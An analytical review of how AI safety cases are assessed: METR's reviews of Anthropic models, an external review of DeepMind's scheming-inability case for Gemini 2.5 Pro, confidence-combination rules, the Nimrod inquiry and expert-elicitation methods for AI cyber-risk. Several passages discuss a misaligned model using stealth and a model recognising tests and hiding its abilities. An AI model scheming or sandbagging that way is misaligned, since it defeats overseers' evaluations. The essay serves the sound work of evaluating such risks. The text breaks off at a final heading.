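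METR disclosed disagreement and uncertainty within its team about its conclusions, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The reviewers saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said they weren't confident in this finding and that their understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times. A reader who can't see the evidence can at least give the doubling more weight than the 12-month outlook.

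### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro from outside, with almost none of this access. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), they report that six people worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Some of the six had never worked on safety cases before.

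Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and listed concerns. The team then examined the case's scope and logic, worked out for itself how harm could occur, weighed the test evidence and wrote three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers make their own assessments before discussing them or reading the developer's, to avoid groupthink. The experimental support for making independent judgements first comes from fields other than AI.

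Barrett and colleagues spent much of their effort finding out what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind had left "severe harm" undefined, having written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that a developer must still state the scale of harm its argument covers, since they can't assess an undefined property. DeepMind also limited its case to "internal deployment" without making clear whether this meant use by its own researchers or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run products that billions of people rely on.

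The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. They cited software failures that caused large losses without anyone at the companies having to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

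The CrowdStrike example is good evidence that ordinary controls can let a disastrous change through, but Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so they show that severe harm is possible without stealth, but not how often a model trying to cause harm would succeed without it. They weaken DeepMind's premise but don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous.

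### Moderate support for one claim, weak support for another

DeepMind supported its other premise, that the model lacked the necessary abilities, with test results. Barrett and colleagues considered expressing the strength of this evidence as likelihood ratios, but instead used five verbal grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They rejected likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, many of the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. The grades describe how far the evidence favours a claim, not how probable the claim is.

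They graded the same test results as evidence for two claims. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. Their grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

Failing the tests is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability on such tasks than that it lacks the ability in deployment, where it might have tools or accumulated context that the tests left out. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model that has the ability on such tasks fails 20% of the time. Failure is then 4.75 times as probable for a model that lacks the ability on such tasks as for one that has it. If only half of the models that have the ability in deployment would also have it on the test tasks,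 models with the ability in deployment would fail about 58% of the time (half at 20% and half at 95%). Failure is then only about 1.7 times as probable for a model that lacks the ability in deployment as for one that has it there.

More tests of the same kind would strengthen the narrow claim much more than the deployment claim. For the deployment claim, a developer would need evidence that models that do poorly on these tasks also have poor ability in real use. Barrett and colleagues called this question transfer, and treated it separately from whether the tasks were good stand-ins for the ability and whether the model had really performed badly on them.

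The two people who weighed the evidence valued the exercise because it made them look at each result from several angles, but reported that its outputs were not directly useful. A decision-maker can't tell from a grade of "weak confirmation" whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The team didn't test how closely different reviewers would agree on the grades.

Barrett and colleagues gave no overall probability of harm. They found that DeepMind had listed several important doubts about its own argument but had neither estimated the risk those doubts left nor explained why it was acceptable. In the reviewers' view, nobody can accept the remaining risk of a safety case in that state. They did not assess confidence in the main claim, because that assessment is most useful once the logic is sound and the doubts have been addressed.

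This verdict is severe partly because the reviewers applied the standard for a document used to decide on deployment, although the purpose of the safety case was unclear. The same paper would have fewer faults if judged as exploratory research, and the reviewers praised its clear structure and its openness about possible objections. They also set out to show that the system was not safe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for confirmation. That approach is good at finding doubts, but the number of doubts it finds does not measure how dangerous the model is.

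### Close access and distance

METR's March review and the DeepMind review used nearly opposite designs.

| | METR on Claude Opus 4.6 | Barrett and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Unredacted report and private answers | Published documents |
| Contact with the developer | Frequent, over about three weeks | A clarification at the start and comments at the end |
| What the grades describe | Information, rigour and agreement | How strongly evidence supports a claim |
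| Verdict on the overall risk | Very low but not negligible | No estimate |

Reviewers can resolve some gaps in a report or safety case if they can question the developer. METR asked Anthropic for more information on over two dozen points, and some of the answers led it to drop or downgrade an issue. Barrett and colleagues usually had to record a gap and move on, or fill it with their own work. They wrote that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. Some of their criticisms may therefore reflect gaps in what DeepMind had published rather than in what it had done.

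Private answers to reviewers don't always help the developer. When METR asked about one worrying test result, Anthropic explained that the experiment had flaws and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes nobody had caught. A single combined grade could not have shown both changes.

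When a reviewer has close access to a developer, readers have to trust the reviewer. METR removed some issues because of information that the public can't see, and Anthropic could veto the March review. A veto can distort the published record, since the vetoed reviews may be the harshest. METR reduced that danger by getting permission to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so that people would notice if none appeared. It also takes no payment from developers for this work, although they give it access to their models.

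All four of METR's 2026 reviews accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of catastrophic risk, even where METR found the argument poor. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low each time. Another is that reviewers who already think a conclusion is plausible look for other support when the developer's argument fails, as METR did in March and May. Both explanations fit the published verdicts, and distinguishing them would require a case in which the conclusion was false. No such case is known among these reviews. For the same reason, nobody can say whether METR or Barrett and colleagues were more accurate.

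Some of the claims that support the verdicts could be checked much sooner. METR complained in March that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. If Anthropic had listed tasks it expected the model to fail, and METR had recorded its own probability of failure for each, a few months of ordinary use would have shown which of them judged the model better.

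## Evidence from safety engineering on confidence in safety cases

METR and the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case graded claims one at a time, but neither published a rule for how much confidence the whole argument deserved. Safety engineers have been proposing such rules since the 1990s. In most of these rules, confidence is the probability that a claim is true, which is different from the risk itself.

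### Combining confidence across claims

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives two rules for estimating confidence in a claim that holds if all its subclaims are true. Under the product rule, the reviewer multiplies the confidence in each subclaim, which is correct if the subclaims are independent. Under the sum of doubts, the reviewer adds up the doubts (100% minus the confidence in each subclaim) and subtracts the total from 100%. For two subclaims at 90% confidence each, the product rule gives 81% and the sum of doubts gives 80%.

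Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both rules on a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The claim is that a developer would detect any new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it: monitoring detects every such attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the company switches the system off within one more day. Each subclaim depends on an item of evidence and an assumption about it, for example that a test of the emergency shutdown was realistic. The seventh component, after these six, is the assumption that the three steps follow one another without delay.

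Suppose a decision-maker wants 95% confidence in the claim, and the reviewer has the same confidence p in all seven components. The two rules give

product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27%

sum of doubts: 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 99.29%.

With 95% confidence in each component, the reviewer would have only 70% confidence overall by the product rule and 65% by the sum of doubts. A complete safety case has many more components, and with 100 of them the reviewer would need about 99.95% confidence in each. Few people could claim even 99.3% confidence in a component such as the executives' willingness to shut down a profitable product on time, which has no base rate.

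For illustration, Barrett and colleagues also assumed much lower confidence in the three subclaims: 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these gives a confidence of 22%. The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero.

### Dependent claims and separate arguments

The seven components are unlikely to be independent, because the same team and budget may support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules. But *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that the sum-of-doubts rule holds however the claims are related. The chance that at least one of seven things is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, and it reaches that sum only if no two can be wrong together.

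At the other extreme, all seven could fail together, perhaps because one overstretched team does all the work. Overall confidence would then equal the confidence in each component, so 95% in each would be enough to reach the target. Each component therefore needs between 95% and 99.3% confidence, depending on how the failures are connected.

Some subclaims depend on earlier ones. Staff can't respond to an attack that nobody has detected, so the reviewer should estimate the chance of a successful response on the assumption that detection succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby read the fragment's estimates this way, which makes the 22% exact given those estimates. In another of their examples, three subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80% multiply to 61%. If knowing that the first is true raises confidence in the second to 89%, and knowing that both are true raises confidence in the third to 95%, the correct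 overall confidence is 76%.

The calculation changes when separate arguments support the same claim. Suppose testing makes an engineer 95% confident that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code makes the engineer 90% confident of it. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the two doubts, 5% and 10%, assuming the methods fail independently. The combined doubt is 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

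Shared causes of failure can reduce the confidence gained from combining tests. Suppose two methods of testing an AI model each leave a 10% doubt that it lacks a dangerous ability. If the doubts are independent, multiplying them gives a combined doubt of 1%. But if half of each doubt is the possibility that the model recognised both tests and hid the ability, the combined doubt is about 5.3%.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by multiplying the result by the reviewer's confidence that the two arguments are different enough. In the software example, 90% confidence lowers the answer from 99.5% to 89.5%, which is below the 95% from testing alone. That can't be right, because doubting that a second argument is independent is no reason to trust the first one less. A better lower limit is the larger of the two separate figures, here 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby give this limit themselves for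 arguments that may overlap completely.

### How far evidence moves belief

Multiplying doubts can also give credit to evidence that contributed nothing. Suppose the engineer was already 90% confident before seeing either result. Testing alone would raise this to 95%, and the code analysis alone would leave it at 90%. By Bayes' rule the two results together justify 95% confidence, but multiplying the 5% and 10% doubts still gives 99.5%.

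Assurance 2.0 therefore has reviewers check how far each item of evidence E changes their belief in a claim C. Barrett and colleagues describe two measures:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

Eells(C, E) = P(C | E) − P(C)

P(C) is the reviewer's probability for the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(C | E) is the probability afterwards. The first measure is named after Keynes but differs from what he called weight.

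Both measures need a prior, which reviewers of catastrophic AI risk may not have. The table applies them, using natural logarithms, to the imaginary test from the theory section. A safe model is 9.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass that test.

| Probability of safety before the test | After a pass | Keynes | Eells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.593 | 0.405 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 0.094 | 0.088 |
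| 99% | 99.9% | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Three reviewers who agree completely about the test would therefore report very different results. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe I. J. Good's measure, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It doesn't depend on a prior, so it is the same in all three rows. Bloomfield and Rushby don't specify how high any of these measures must be. Barrett and colleagues presume that the required level depends on the system and the harm it could do.

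A second piece of evidence for a claim adds most when, having seen the first, we would expect the second only if the claim were true. Running the same test again adds little, because a model that passed once will probably pass again whether or not it is safe.

### NASA's examination of twelve techniques

Other researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probabilities that depend on one another. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which keep uncertainty about a claim separate from disbelief in it, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed them to see whether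 the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine techniques and had no suitable worked example to change for the other three.

In one counterexample, Graydon and Holloway took an example of an aggregation method by Ayoub and colleagues and extended it to 21 hazards, nearly all with good evidence that engineers had eliminated them. The method gave the whole argument a sufficiency score of 0.801. They then replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that was almost worthless, cutting that hazard's score from 0.8 to 0.05. The overall score fell only to 0.765, and the argument still counted as acceptable under the method. Averaging would produce about the same drop, since a loss of 0.75 spread over 21 hazards is 0.036. But one uncontrolled hazard can destroy an aircraft, even if engineers have dealt well with the other 20.

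Graydon and Holloway next merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score dropped to 0.079, and the argument became unacceptable. They also tested a different group's technique by reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%. The calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

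A third technique scores evidence with a questionnaire. One question is whether there is information on the competence of the staff who compiled a list of hazards. Graydon and Holloway point out that a long record of incompetence would justify a confident "yes". Someone reviewing an AI safety case could make the same mistake by checking that a developer has documented something without judging what the document shows.

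The inventors had offered little evidence that their techniques for calculating confidence were accurate. One group surveyed 21 safety experts, of whom 13 agreed that its technique would lead to more accurate assessments and eight were neutral. The experts had only watched a presentation, so their answers show only that the technique seemed promising. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should use such calculations to decide whether to put a critical system into service until researchers have validated the techniques.

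Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids these failures because reviewers must judge the argument logically sound before they calculate anything, so they would already have rejected a claim with almost worthless evidence. This answers the extreme examples but not the milder ones. If 19 claims have 95% confidence and one has 70%, a reviewer might accept them all as true, and the average would still be about 94%.

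The product rule doesn't hide a weak claim in this way, but every added claim lowers the result, so a developer who states more assumptions gets a lower score than one who leaves them unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either of their original rules for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly reflect the structure of the argument.

For an argument divided by hazard, they now average the confidence in each part, weighted by that hazard's share of the risk. For three hazards with confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% and shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the weighted average is 90.5%, while the product of the confidence levels is 68%. The average is the chance that the system will cope with whichever hazard arises. A reviewer of catastrophic risk will often need the product instead, which is the chance that the system can cope with all three.

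### Using the numbers to find weak points

Defenders of quantification mostly make the more modest claim that the exercise is useful even if nobody trusts the final number. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible figures but thought the attempt could improve a safety case by showing which doubts matter most. In their fragment, raising confidence in detection from 48% to 90% would lift the product from 22% to 41%, while raising confidence in the revision step from 81% to 99% would lift it only to 27%. Even with fairly large errors in these estimates, detection would still be the first thing to improve.

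Bloomfield and Rushby give another example, with invented numbers, in which engineers test a program against a standard of correct output that may contain mistakes. An incorrect program passes 33% of the time and a correct one 98.5%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3. Changing the example's inputs shows that the unreliable standard partly explains this low ratio. If engineers first check that the specification is easy to test, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time, and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

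A much better test raises confidence that a passing program is correct only from 99.5% to 99.85%, because the model's starting confidence in the program is 98.5%. A manager who saw only the final confidence would hardly notice the improvement.

These examples show how numbers could help, but neither includes a comparison group, so reviewers might have found the same weak points by discussing the argument for as long without numbers. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had a similar experience with their verbal grades. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Barrett's team used a panel of language models to estimate some probabilities, which provides inputs but doesn't show how to combine them.

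### The Nimrod safety case

Reviewers can also fail without making a calculation error. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, strongly criticised the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

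BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The catastrophic fire hazard that the inquiry linked to the accident had both labels, so the two groups overlapped, and between 40% and 70% of the hazards had at least one label.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work properly and they could sign it off. The ministry accepted the safety case with little review or challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. The inquiry complained that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked "intelligent questions". BAE Systems responded that nobody would ever conclusively determine the cause of the accident, according to Business & Human Rights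 Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

The ministry's reviewers could have rejected this safety case by counting the hazards that were still open, without knowing the probability of fire. Assurance 2.0 requires this check because an unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the conclusion. A reviewer of an AI safety case can apply the same rule without a base rate.

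The Nimrod reviewers accepted the work as finished even though hazards remained unclassified. In Smithson and colleagues' gallery experiment, by contrast, many participants assumed the worst about doubtful artworks. This may be because the participants could see what was undetermined, while BAE Systems had given the reviewers the impression that the job was complete.

The Nimrod example shows that appointing an independent adviser doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the basic contents of a safety case. But it is a single example, and investigators examined it because it ended in disaster. It can't show how often reviewers accept poor safety cases, or how many aircraft have flown safely with equally bad ones.

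### Confirmation bias and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the format encourages such failures. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warns that engineers whose task is to argue that a system is safe will fall into confirmation bias, looking for evidence of safety and giving too little attention to signs of danger. In her view, they should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. In a 2014 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, she added that following a prescribed process avoids the problem, because the developer doesn't choose what to show the regulator.

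According to Graydon and Holloway, a British committee in the 1970s found that detailed prescriptive rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date soon after they took effect. Britain extended the use of safety cases partly for that reason. A regulator would struggle to prescribe the right tests for AI, because it changes faster than most of the industries the committee studied and has no established standard like those for aircraft software or car electronics. Someone would also have to interpret the results, so bias could enter even if the developer didn't choose the tests.

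Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases, such as the idea that developers write them only after finishing a system, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. They add that the question of whether a method works applies to every safety activity. The lack of evidence that safety cases work is therefore not a reason to think that the alternatives work better.

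Feakins and colleagues blame "paper safety" on badly written safety cases, and recommend managing risk from the start of development until the system is retired. Greenblatt, a critic of AI safety cases, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues similarly reply that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risk throughout development. But if every failed safety case is counted as badly written, no failure can count against the method. A fairer test would be how often ordinary companies under commercial pressure manage to write good safety cases.

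Another response is to have someone argue the opposite side. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how Assurance 2.0 includes a search for defeaters, in which people build counter-arguments to the main claims. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer and the challenger to a prosecutor, and expect their biases largely to cancel out. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the fact that the reviewers had no wish to confirm that the system was safe. The biases will cancel only if the two sides are about equally well informed, but an AI developer usually knows far more about its model than an outside challenger does.

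Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". The British government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to the military aviation regulator set up after the inquiry (UK MAA, 2014). In their framework for AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues have since suggested reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities have already considered and rejected risk cases. That rejection was a policy decision, so it doesn't show whether people who write or read risk cases would notice more dangers.

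### How well people judge safety arguments

Experiments could settle part of this dispute, but the closest one Graydon and Holloway found measured consistency rather than the ability to find flaws. Cyra and Górski divided 31 master's students into three groups, each judging a different type of argument step on a five-point scale. When students judged the same step twice, their answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of step. The results of Cyra and Górski's formula differed from the students' judgements by about as much, 0.66 to 1.10 points.

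The formula therefore predicted a student's answer about as well as the student's own earlier answer did. But Cyra and Górski tuned and tested the formula on the same experiment, which may have made it look more accurate than it is. They also had no correct answers to check the students' against, so the formula may reproduce the students' mistakes. For people reading AI safety cases, the inconsistency in each student's own answers matters more than the formula's accuracy. If experienced reviewers are no more consistent, a difference of one grade between two reviews may mean very little.

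In the 2014 mailing-list exchange with Leveson, another contributor listed experiments that would address confirmation bias directly. Researchers could test which kinds of error reviewers catch and miss, and whether writing out the argument helps or hinders them in finding its weaknesses. They could also test whether reviewers find fewer flaws if they are first told that a system is probably safe. A reviewer who sees an AI developer's "very low" rating before the evidence is in much the same position.

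## Trials of methods for eliciting probabilities from experts

The rules for combining confidence in a safety case require a figure for every component. Where nobody has measured how often a component fails, the figure has to come from people. Elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining it. Researchers have tested several such procedures on questions with known answers. Since 2025 they have also used these procedures to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, where few of the answers will ever be known.

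### Weighting experts by their record

In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method that gives more influence to experts who do well on test questions.

1. The analyst writes ten or more calibration questions in the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.
2. Each expert answers these and the real questions with three numbers. The expert gives the true value a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
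3. The analyst scores each expert's calibration. Over many questions, about 5% of the true values should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest.
4. The analyst also scores how narrow the expert's ranges are, and multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. An expert whose calibration is below a cut-off gets no weight.

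The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. If s is the share of the N true values that fell in a band, and p is the share that should have, the analyst adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four bands and calculates

2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

then compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose there are 20 calibration questions. For one expert, two true values fall below the range, eight in each of the middle bands and two above it, which gives a score of 0.62. For another expert, five fall in each band, so half the true values lie outside a range that should hold 90% of them. That expert scores about 0.00014 and will have almost no say in the result, however narrow the ranges.

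*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of 73 studies that found that weighting experts by their answers to calibration questions can improve a group's judgements. To test the weights fairly, researchers have to calculate them from some calibration questions and check them on others, because experts who get high weights from a set of questions will look good on that set.

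Weighting experts by performance sometimes makes little difference. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reanalyse a 2019 study in which 22 specialists used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the median was about 120 millimetres with equal weights and similar with performance weights.

### Delphi rounds

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing and separately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates, the main arguments and the reasons for any outliers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing much. Because the summary is anonymous, nobody has to contradict a senior colleague openly.

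The method is slow. According to Lorenz and Fritz, three rounds typically take three to four months, and a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years.

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate individual estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

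Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is weak evidence that the answer is right. If every expert moves halfway towards the group's average, the spread halves but the average stays the same. A decision-maker who sees only the final round could mistake the narrow spread for a sign that the experts know the answer.

### The IDEA protocol on the Great Barrier Reef

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps Delphi's two rounds but doesn't ask for agreement. Experts investigate the question and make a private first estimate. They discuss the anonymous results to clarify the question's wording and share evidence, then make a second private estimate. The analyst aggregates the second estimates mathematically, usually by averaging.

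Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 questions about conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef in 2016, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish on one reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, and 58 of them stayed for the second round. Thirteen of the questions could later be scored.

The typical group's score on the study's error measure fell from 0.031 in the first round to 0.027 in the second. The typical individual scored 0.035 in the second round, so averaging a few people's answers helped more than the second round did. The researchers had rescaled all the ranges so that they should contain the true value 80% of the time. The groups' ranges contained it 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second.

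Some of the largest corrections came from clearing up mistakes. One participant had entered 60 starfish per survey tow and changed the answer to 0.6 after checking the data; the true figure was 0.14. Another had put the reef near the wrong town. Participants revised a median of three of their 13 best guesses, and about two-thirds of their revisions brought them closer to the truth. Hemming and colleagues had no control group, so they can't tell whether the discussion helped or whether people would have improved just by looking at their answers again.

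The study also gives reasons to doubt the usual ways of choosing experts. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Participants nominated more men than women as experts (85 to 37), but the typical woman's ranges held the true value 81% of the time and the typical man's 61%, partly because the women's ranges were somewhat wider. A pool of all 58 people was no more accurate than the average group of five to nine, so a review body can get most of the benefit of averaging from a small panel.

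In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, five groups of five people used IDEA to judge whether 25 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. They classified 84% correctly. Their task was closer to a safety case reviewer's because they were judging claims that someone else had written, but large replication projects had already shown roughly how often such claims fail.

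### The four-step question

People's ranges are usually too narrow. When people give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value, it often does so only about half the time. IDEA tries to reduce this overconfidence with a four-step question.

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

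The older three-step version fixes the confidence level in advance, for example by asking for a range that is 80% likely to contain the answer. The four-step version lets people choose a range first and then say how confident they are that it contains the answer. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies in which 79 specialists in public health and ecology answered four-step questions. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time contained it 68% of the time, so the experts were overconfident by about 12 percentage points.

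In the two studies that compared the formats, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations relative to the three-step one (uncertainty interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to large.

Asking for the range before the best guess is also meant to make people consider extreme possibilities before they settle on a number. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested this order on 550 adults in three experiments. The average error was slightly smaller in all nine comparisons when the best guess came last, by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points overall in each experiment, but only one of the nine differences was significant. The order had no effect on calibration. It may therefore help a little, and it takes no extra work.

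Suppose two experts estimate the chance that a criminal group using a certain AI model would succeed in building working malware. One gives a range of 10% to 40% with 60% confidence, and the other gives 15% to 35% with 90% confidence. The analyst can't average these ranges until they express the same confidence. Hemming and colleagues stretch or shrink each side of the range in proportion:

new lowest = best − (best − lowest) × target / stated confidence

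new highest = best + (highest − best) × target / stated confidence.

With a target of 80%, the first expert's range grows by a third and the second's shrinks by a ninth.

| | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Stated confidence | Range at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 6.7% to 46.7% |
| Expert 2 | 15% | 25% | 35% | 90% | 16.1% to 33.9% |
| Average | | 22.5% | | | 11.4% to 40.3% |

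The analyst shows the experts their adjusted ranges before the second round so they can object if the new limits don't match their beliefs.

This arithmetic works badly for very small probabilities. If an expert's best guess is 1%, with a range of 0.1% to 5% and 50% confidence, the adjusted lower limit is −0.4%. Hemming and colleagues cut off values below 0% or above 100%, which would make the limit zero and imply that the event might be impossible. Stretching the range on a logarithmic scale instead gives about 0.025% to 13%. Neither rule is obviously right, and a panel on catastrophic risk would have to choose one before seeing the experts' answers.

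Ranges around a probability are also harder to check than ranges around a quantity. Divers could count the starfish and check whether the number fell inside an expert's range. But if an expert says that an attack has a 10% to 40% chance of success and it succeeds, the success doesn't show whether the true chance was in that range.

### Training people to look for base rates

From 2011 to 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence community paid five university teams to find better ways of forecasting world events, according to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*. One of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, gave some of its forecasters a short course in probability that taught them, among other things, to start from base rates and compare reference classes.

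For example, a forecaster asked whether a president will lose office this year might find that the country's presidents lost office in 10% of past years, and that 30% of leaders elsewhere who faced mass protests lost office in a given year. Comparing the two classes suggests starting between 10% and 30%, and closer to 30% if the protests are large.

Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the course took less than an hour and reduced forecasters' error by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained group, over four years of tournaments. A 10% reduction is equivalent to raising a forecast from 60% to 62% for an event that then happens. That is a good improvement for an hour's training, but the course combined several lessons, so we can't tell how much of it came from teaching base rates.

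A reviewer of AI risk can follow the same steps, but the reference classes proposed for advanced AI give starting points much further apart than 10% and 30%. The forecasters in the course also saw how their questions turned out.

### From hacking tasks to successful attacks

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA to turn AI test results into a probability of harm. They chose five hacking challenges from Cybench, a standard set of 40, and ranked them by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They asked cybersecurity experts to assume that a given challenge was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate the probability that a criminal group with that model would successfully build and deploy malware inside a large company. Professional forecasters had put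 the probability without AI at 25%.

Murray and colleagues invited 20 people to a two-hour online workshop, and the nine who attended discussed the tasks in two separate groups. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. The organisers later excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question, and two more had left halfway through, so only five people's estimates remained for the three hardest tasks. The table gives each group's average before and after discussion, calculated from the published individual answers.

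| Fastest human time on the task | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% → 72% | 38% → 38% |

Group B's fall on the easiest task came almost entirely from one expert, who lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%. On the hardest task, nobody in either group changed their estimate by more than five percentage points.

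The two groups had the same materials but ended 34 points apart on the hardest task. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them greatly. Group B thought that hacking challenges were tidy puzzles, whereas building real malware means handling many connected problems at once. If the organisers had recruited only one of these groups, they would have reported a final probability of either 72% or 38%, with close agreement among the experts.

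It isn't clear how much of the gap the discussions caused. The groups gave nearly identical final answers on the first task, but their first estimates on the next task were already 16 points apart. Either the first discussion had led the groups to think differently about the next task, or their members had differed all along. If the groups had exchanged arguments before giving their final estimates, it would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

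Some of the experts also understood the question differently. They asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Several said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had encouraged them to raise their estimate each time.

### Whole models of cyber risk

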